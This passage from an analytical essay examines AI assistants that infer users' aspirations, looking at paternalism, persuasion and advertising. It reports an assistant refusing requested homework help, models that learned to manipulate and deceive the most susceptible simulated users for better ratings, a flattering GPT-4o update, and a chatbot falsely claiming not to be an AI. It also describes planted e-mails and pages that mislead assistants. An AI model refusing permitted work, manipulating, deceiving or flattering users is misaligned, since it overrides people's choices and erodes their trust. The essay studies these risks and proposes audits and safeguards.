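Researchers have so far tested these policies only indirectly. Of the models that Cheng and colleagues compared directly, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 most often gave users a judgement, even when they hadn't asked for one. This fits poorly with helping users make their own decisions. But the researchers scored the form of the answers, and a frank opinion can help someone decide. Kelley and Riedl tested Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and eight other models on single answers, but used only Qwen in the ten-round test of long-term goals. To test the written policies, researchers would have to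 give each company's current models conflicts like the student's and ask users some weeks later whether the model had been right to comply or object.

### The paternalism objection

Suppose the assistant refuses to write the sorting program because the student wants to learn. She may have already considered this and decided that the newspaper article matters more tonight. People can have a long-term goal without working toward it every evening. By refusing, the assistant overrides her choice for her own good, which philosophers call paternalism.

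The objection would hold even if every inference were correct and every company meant well, so it is separate from the danger that a company will deliberately steer its users. A friend who hides the student's laptop so that she will sleep may be right about what she needs, but should still have asked her. Acting without asking is harder to justify for an assistant used by millions of people, because it has less information about most of them than a friend would and applies much the same policy to all of them.

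One reply is that a system can't avoid taking sides. A feed has to put something first, and ranking by clicks already favours the impulsive self over the deliberate one. This is a good reply for feeds, where a user who opens the app hasn't asked for anything in particular. It works less well for assistants, because the student has made a clear request and the obvious default is to do what she asked, which requires no theory about her.

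An instruction given in advance makes a stronger case for refusing. If she told the assistant on Sunday not to do her homework, it would be enforcing her own rule by refusing on Thursday. But she made the rule before the editor sent her the article, and she may have learned something since. She could choose in advance how hard the rule should be to cancel. An assistant that has only inferred such a rule from her chats has no comparable permission.

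Designers can also answer the objection by giving users more control. The assistant can ask before acting on a goal, show the goals it has inferred, and let the user edit them or switch the system off. Dawn, the assistant that proposed actions based on people's screen recordings, gave users some of this control by presenting its proposals to them before acting.

Asking works well when the question is specific and comes at the right moment, such as "Shall I write this, or go through it with you?" The student can answer in a few seconds without finding a settings page. But too many such questions would teach her to click through without reading. Developers also have a reason to avoid them. The retrained models in Cheng's study asked more clarifying questions, and a program that estimates how much people will like an answer scored them lower for it.

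### If few people look

A bigger problem with settings pages is that typically only a fraction of users adopt the controls, according to *Long-Term User Value* (2025), a Knight-Georgetown Institute policy brief on recommender systems. The brief recommends treating the preferences people express through controls as the best evidence of what they value in the long term. For users who don't adopt them, it suggests using the accounts they follow, surveys, or predictions based on what other users have said.

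Suppose a platform has 100 million users and has inferred the wrong goal for 20 million of them. If 5 per cent of users check their inferred goals and correct every mistake they find, a million people's goals are fixed and 19 million people's are still wrong. The company can truthfully say that everyone is free to edit their goals, but this does almost nothing for the people who never look. They may also have the least time, or the least confidence in their own judgement against the system's.

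The company therefore has to decide what happens to someone who never opens the page. Let e be the share of inferences that are wrong, G the gain when the system acts on a right one, and H the harm when it acts on a wrong one. On average, a system that acts without waiting for permission gives such a person

(1 − e) × G − e × H

while a system that waits gives them nothing. With e at 0.2, acting by default does more good than harm as long as a mistake costs less than four times what a success gains. The share of people who look at their settings doesn't affect this comparison, because those who look can get what they want under either default.

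The comparison favours gentle measures. If a feed wrongly adds a lecture on algorithms, the user scrolls past it and loses a second or two. If an assistant wrongly refuses to help with an assignment, she may fail the course. A platform could reasonably add the lecture by default, but it should get her explicit agreement before refusing help. Even then, the calculation doesn't fully answer the paternalism objection, because an average gain across millions of people doesn't mean that any one of them consented. Somebody also has to decide what counts as a gain, and a company that believes in its product can easily overestimate G.

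Platforms could also show people the information instead of waiting for them to look. Cheng and colleagues did this by giving their participants a report, and most were surprised by what they learned. But the researchers were paying them, and only 52 of the 139 people who qualified finished the study, since they first had to download their chat histories and come back another day. A company already has the histories and could show each user a short summary every few months.

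An assistant could write the program for the student at eleven at night and offer to go through it with her on Saturday. If she declines every week, she may have given up on mastering the subject or be having a busy term. Her refusals look the same in either case, so the assistant would have to ask her.

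## How could the inference be manipulated or misused?

An assistant that asks the student why she keeps declining can also influence her answer. If it suggests that she has outgrown her plan to become a researcher, she may decide that she has, and finished programs will then please her more. Training an assistant to satisfy its users can produce this effect even if nobody intends it, because the assistant can satisfy a user either by giving her more of what she wants or by getting her to want something easier to supply.

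### When the system changes the goal

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, describe this problem mathematically. Developers usually train a system to maximise a reward, a score for how much a person likes each thing it does, and they assume that her way of scoring stays fixed. Carroll and colleagues let it depend on her state of mind, which the system's own actions can change. Many recommender systems in effect add up the scores people give at the time:

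Total reward = score of action 1 by her first state of mind + score of action 2 by her second state of mind + …

Suppose the assistant helps the student with two assignments, and she rates each session from 0 to 10. As long as she wants to master her subject, she gives tutoring a 6 and a finished program a 3. But if the assistant uses the first session to persuade her that programmers no longer need to understand algorithms, she will give tutoring a 2 and a finished program a 10.

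| | First session | Second session | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tutor her both times | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Write both programs and change her mind | 3 | 10 | 13 |

The assistant scores more by changing a user's mind, although it loses points at first. Tutoring scores higher by her original standards (12 to 6), but the finished programs score higher by her new ones (20 to 4). The scores don't show which standards to trust.

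In an example from Carroll and colleagues, a system can turn a man called Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Bob scores the first dose of conspiracy content at −100 and each later dose at +100, so the total is zero after two steps and positive from the third. They also prove a more general result for a simple setting in which a person can move from one state of mind to another but not back. If the person's average score after the change is higher than it could be without it, a system that plans far enough ahead will cause the change.

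Planning only one step ahead would protect the student in the table, since 6 is higher than 3, but not from clickbait, which scores well immediately and disappoints her later. A developer could instead score everything by the person's original preferences, but these may be bad for him. A therapy chatbot built this way would encourage the unhealthy thinking that its user Charlie approved of on his first day, even if he was about to question it. It could also push Derek, who wants to be a poet, to become one and remain one, although he would hate the life once he had it.

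Carroll and colleagues compare eight such objectives and find flaws in all of them. The most cautious objective allows a system to do only what every version of the person would consider at least as good as having no system. In Bob's case, the system can do nothing.

They also point out that the same numbers can fit a story in which the influence seems welcome. If the conspiracies are replaced with classical music, and the −100 with the boredom of the first lessons, Bob becomes much like Callard's music student. A system that has only the ratings therefore can't distinguish good teaching from manipulation. This is a serious difficulty for anyone who wants a model to support aspirations, because a person with an aspiration hopes her preferences will change.

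The argument is theoretical, but experiments soon followed. For *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues trained small language models on ratings from simulated users, in settings such as therapy-like chats and booking assistance. The models learned to manipulate and deceive users to earn better ratings. When only 2 per cent of users were open to manipulation, the models learned to recognise and target them while behaving well with everyone else. Further safety training helped in some settings, but in others it made the manipulation subtler.

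A milder problem reached real users in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model that made it excessively flattering, then withdrew the update within days. The company later said one likely cause was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had weakened other signals that limited flattery. The episode shows that ratings can reward a model for pleasing people over helping them, but it doesn't show that the model changed anyone's long-term aims. To find that out, researchers would have to follow users for months and compare them with people who had used a different version.

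### Understanding people without serving them

A company could also steer its users on purpose. Yun and colleagues, whose participants chatted with a bot called Day for a month, warn of "weaponized empathy". They use the term for replies that sound caring and understanding but are optimised to steer the user or extract information. An assistant that knows the student wants to become a researcher could point her to a free summer placement. It could also appeal to that aspiration against her interests, to sell her an expensive preparatory course by describing it as something serious researchers do.

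A simple instruction can produce this kind of warmth. Day, which was instructed to chat like a good friend, told participants that it lived in the Pacific Northwest and was not an AI. One of them said afterwards that "in the background ... Day was taking notes".

People also manipulate one another, but Yun and colleagues reply that we can usually guess a person's motives, such as money or affection, and can read faces for signs of deceit. A human manipulator also has a reputation and feelings at stake, and a chatbot has neither. This reply is only partly convincing, because con artists fool people face to face every day and the company behind a chatbot has a reputation to lose. A better argument comes from their study, in which participants could read the model's reasons for every inference about them but could not tell from those reasons whose interests the inference would serve. Day had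 no hidden objective, so the warning about weaponized empathy concerns what a company could build.

### Does knowing the person make persuasion stronger?

Language models are persuasive. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, had AI systems and human persuaders hold text conversations with 6,923 people in Britain, without telling them whether they were talking to an AI or a human. On political questions, the AI systems shifted opinions 4.6 points further on a 100-point scale than elite debaters did, although the debaters had helped choose the topics, had researched them for about eight hours and could win bonuses. In another experiment, each person had a £1 bonus to keep or donate to Save the Children. Compared with a chat about something unrelated, professional fundraisers raised the average donation by about 7p and the AI raised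 it by 21p.

The AI's advantage over human debaters seems to come from how much information it gives. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. The information didn't have to be true, and people who heard a larger share of false claims were hardly any more likely to feel that their partner had made things up.

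Five to ten months later, the effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and a few months after the donation experiment, the researchers could no longer detect any effect on giving. But the participants had only a few short conversations, whereas someone who talks to an assistant every day could hear the same case repeatedly. Hackenburg and colleagues say researchers still need to test whether repetition sustains the effect.

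That study didn't test whether knowing the individual helps, but an earlier one did. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with almost 77,000 participants. Some models received a participant's opinion on the issue and reasons for it, and some had also learned from facts such as age and party. Personalisation added 0.43 points on average and never more than 1. By comparison, telling a model to concentrate on facts and evidence added 2.3 points over simply telling it to be persuasive.

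The same researchers trained a second model to predict how far each possible reply would move someone's opinion, then had chatbots send the highest-scoring of at least twelve candidates. This raised a small open model's effect on opinion from about 6 points to 9, matching a much larger commercial model. So an operator can change people's minds cheaply and without profiling them. In these experiments, the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

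Other researchers think personalisation matters more. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) says there is a consensus that it is decisive, and cites an experiment by Salvi and colleagues in which it raised the odds of persuasion by 81.2 per cent. That increase would turn a 30 per cent chance of success into about 44 per cent. But the experiment compared GPT-4, given personal data, with human debaters who had none, so the figure combines the effect of the data with the effect of using GPT-4. There is also no consensus. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) cites other large studies in which targeted messages did little better than strong generic ones, and *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found only one study that had explicitly used personalisation.

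In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), personalised appeals for donations beat generic ones in one of two studies, but appeals written for the wrong sort of person did worse than generic ones in both. A bad user model can therefore be worse for a persuader than none. Poor user models may partly explain the small effects of personalisation so far, since even digital twins built from 500 survey answers captured little of what distinguishes one person from another. If models get better at learning what people aspire to, they may also become more useful to anyone who wants to exploit those aspirations. No study described here gave a persuader a person's aspirations, and most of the large ones were about politics, where one good argument can work on nearly everybody. Knowing people's aspirations is more useful to someone selling a preparatory course, who can target those who want to do research.

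The effect of warmth alone is less certain. *Sensed but Not Told* describes recent experiments in which giving chatbots more emotional language or a different personality changed how much people trusted them, but did not consistently change what people gave to charity. A company could still profit from that trust, because people who trust a chatbot may tell it more.

### Advertising

Companies already use conversations to choose advertisements. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues, 2026) notes that OpenAI has introduced personalised advertisements in ChatGPT based on what the user is discussing. In rules published in January 2026, OpenAI said that advertising would not influence ChatGPT's answers, that advertisers would not see conversations, and that users could switch personalisation off. Meta announced in October 2025 that it would use people's exchanges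 with its AI assistant to select the posts and advertisements they see, except for exchanges on sensitive subjects such as religion, health and politics. The change did not initially apply in the European Union or Britain. Anthropic said in February 2026 that it would keep Claude free of advertising.

Keeping conversations from advertisers protects people from one kind of exposure, but advertisers can still target them. A seller of preparatory courses doesn't need to read the student's chats if it can pay the company to show its advertisement to people who hope to become researchers. The company does the matching, and the seller doesn't learn her name unless she clicks.

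*LLM-Generated Ads* (2025) summarises earlier work showing that people often fail to notice personalised advertisements in a chatbot's answers unless the advertisements are disclosed. Disclosure also makes people trust the chatbot less and find the advertisements more intrusive, which gives a company a reason to make its labels easy to miss.

### Users who know they are being watched

Users can mislead the system too. In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024), Sarah Cen, Andrew Ilyas and colleagues told some people that a music recommender relied mainly on likes and dislikes, and others that it relied mainly on listening time. The first group used the like and dislike buttons 1.9 times as often as the second. People were evidently trying to influence what the system learned about them, so their clicks reflected that aim as well as what they enjoyed.

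This can help. If the student leaves celebrity stories unopened so that her feed won't fill up with them, she is acting on a desire about her own desires, which gives the system better evidence of her goals than her impulses would have. But she would have other reasons to pretend if her university supplied the assistant and her lecturers could see its summary of her. She might ask it a few earnest questions about research and discuss her doubts elsewhere. Yun and colleagues asked participants to imagine showing maps of their conversations to employers, friends or family. Many wanted an accurate map for themselves but wanted to choose what others saw. One profile can't easily serve both purposes, because people stop being candid when they expect the wrong people to see it.

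### Words that belong to someone else

A system can also attribute other people's words to the user. Monteiro and colleagues found several accidental cases when they showed 18 ChatGPT users what a model could infer from their histories. One participant had pasted in a job description, and the model treated a detail in it as a fact about the participant. Other mistaken inferences came from a second person using the same account, or from class assignments that the model treated as lasting interests.

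Someone, such as a seller or a political campaign, could deliberately mislead an assistant about what its user wants through the e-mails, shared documents and web pages it reads on her behalf. If the assistant stores its inferences, the mistake could also affect later conversations. The user may even accept the false aim as her own if it is flattering or plausible.

Designers can reduce the risk by recording who wrote each piece of text and why it is there, and by never treating other people's words as the user's statements about herself. The system should also ask her before acting on an aim she has not stated. These measures can still fail, because people often quote others and a model can misjudge who is speaking.

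### What people are willing to have inferred

Monteiro and colleagues built their tool by adapting the General User Model to exported chat histories. The 18 participants rated 215 inferences about themselves. They had picked half of these, and the tool had selected the rest as especially sensitive. Participants were mostly curious, and their comfort averaged about 4 out of 5. They considered 77 per cent of the inferences accurate, but 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one.

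People were least comfortable with inferences that were both intrusive and surprising, which had an average comfort score of 1.7, compared with 3.2 for those that were intrusive but expected. One woman said "Oh, my God, it knows" when she saw the inference that she might be socially isolated. She hadn't realised that anyone could work it out from her chats, though she didn't say it was wrong. Of the 166 inferences that people called accurate, they considered 23 not worth the system having. One person who used ChatGPT mainly for work saw no reason for it to store anything about family.

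The recipient mattered even more:

| Who would use the inference | Average comfort, from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|
| The AI company, to improve later conversations | 3.75 |
| Advertisers, to show relevant advertisements | 2.58 |
| Other companies' tools, to act for the user | 2.34 |

Participants reasoned that they had made a bargain with the AI company but not with the other recipients. Each question paired a recipient with a use, so the study can't fully separate objections to who receives the inference from objections to how it is used. This matters now that AI companies sell advertising themselves. A user who is happy for OpenAI to use an inference about her to improve her conversations may object when OpenAI uses it for advertising, even if the inference never leaves the company.

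Yun's participants drew a similar distinction. Although 14 of the 20 did not feel uneasy about seeing their conversations analysed, 17 worried about companies using the technology to build profiles of people's values. Yun's and Monteiro's groups were both small, and everyone in them had volunteered to let researchers analyse their chats, so people in general may be warier. Monteiro's participants were also unusually familiar with AI.

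People wanted finer control over inferences than turning them on or off. Some wanted to correct false inferences, and others wanted to keep true ones but stop anyone else from using them. They also wanted inferences to expire when a task ended and companies to ask before sharing anything.

### Which safeguards would help?

The simplest safeguard is to show users the evidence for each inference. The participant with the pasted job description could see at once where the mistake came from, and users could spot much planted text the same way. But the evidence would not reveal the motive behind a recommendation. The student could check that the assistant had good grounds for thinking she wanted to do research and still not know why it was recommending that particular course. A fluent explanation can also persuade people when it is wrong, because they tend to trust automated systems too much (automation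 bias).

Editing can correct false inferences, provided people look at them and the system does not draw the same conclusion again from the same old chats. Monteiro and colleagues argue that editing would make assistants more useful as well as more private, because the inferences that disturbed people were often wrong or out of date. But a corrected profile is also more useful to a manipulator. Making inferences expire limits how long anyone can exploit a passing weakness, such as a week of exam stress. If everything expired after a month, though, the assistant would forget the student's hope of becoming a researcher along with a recipe she looked up, so aims she has confirmed should last longer than guesses about her mood.

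Processing on the user's own device would keep recordings and inferences off the company's servers, and so away from its staff, its advertisers and anyone who broke in. The software could still manipulate the user, because the company would have trained the model and could have rewarded it for steering people. A deceptive e-mail can also mislead a local model as easily as a remote one.

Separating inferences from advertising would remove an obvious reason to exploit them. If the rule covered the company's own advertising business as well as outside buyers, it would also match what Monteiro's participants wanted. But the assistant in the two-session example had no advertiser. It changed the student's mind because her ratings went up, and a company that earns its money from subscriptions also has reason to want high ratings.

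Outside auditors could look for manipulation that a single user can't see. They could send an assistant the same request from many invented users with different goals and weaknesses, then check whether its advice shifts towards whatever earns the company money. They would have to choose these users carefully, because Williams's models manipulated only the 2 per cent of users who were susceptible. At that rate, an auditor who tried 30 users at random would have a 55 per cent chance of including no susceptible users, and would need about 150 to be 95 per cent sure of including at least one.

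Slow changes in people's aims are harder to audit. Carroll and colleagues define a system's influence relative to how a person's preferences would have developed without it. Auditors could approximate this by having the company give a random group of volunteers a version that stores no inferences, then comparing their aims with those of the other volunteers after a year. This would reveal a general drift away from research careers, for example, but people would still have to judge whether the drift was bad.

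Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that distort people's behaviour through subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques, or by exploiting vulnerabilities arising from age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. The ban applies whether the distortion is the system's objective or only its effect. But the distortion must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. If the system uses subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques, it must also lead people to decisions they would not otherwise have made. The ban could well apply to a chatbot that used a debtor's desperation to sell him a ruinous loan, but it would be difficult to apply to an assistant that gradually talked the student out of research, especially if she was content with the result.

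The EU's data protection law gives people the right to see and correct the personal data a company holds about them. They can also object to profiling for direct marketing, and the company must then stop. A separate law, the Digital Services Act, bans online platforms from targeting advertisements by profiling people on sensitive data such as their health, religion or political opinions. A wish to become a researcher is not sensitive data of this kind, so the seller of the preparatory course could still pay to reach the student unless she objected.

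If she later complained that the assistant had manipulated her into buying it, a regulator would have to establish what she would have done otherwise, which nobody can do with certainty for one person. The company may be able to estimate this for its users as a group, because companies routinely test new features on only some users, and a regulator could demand the results.
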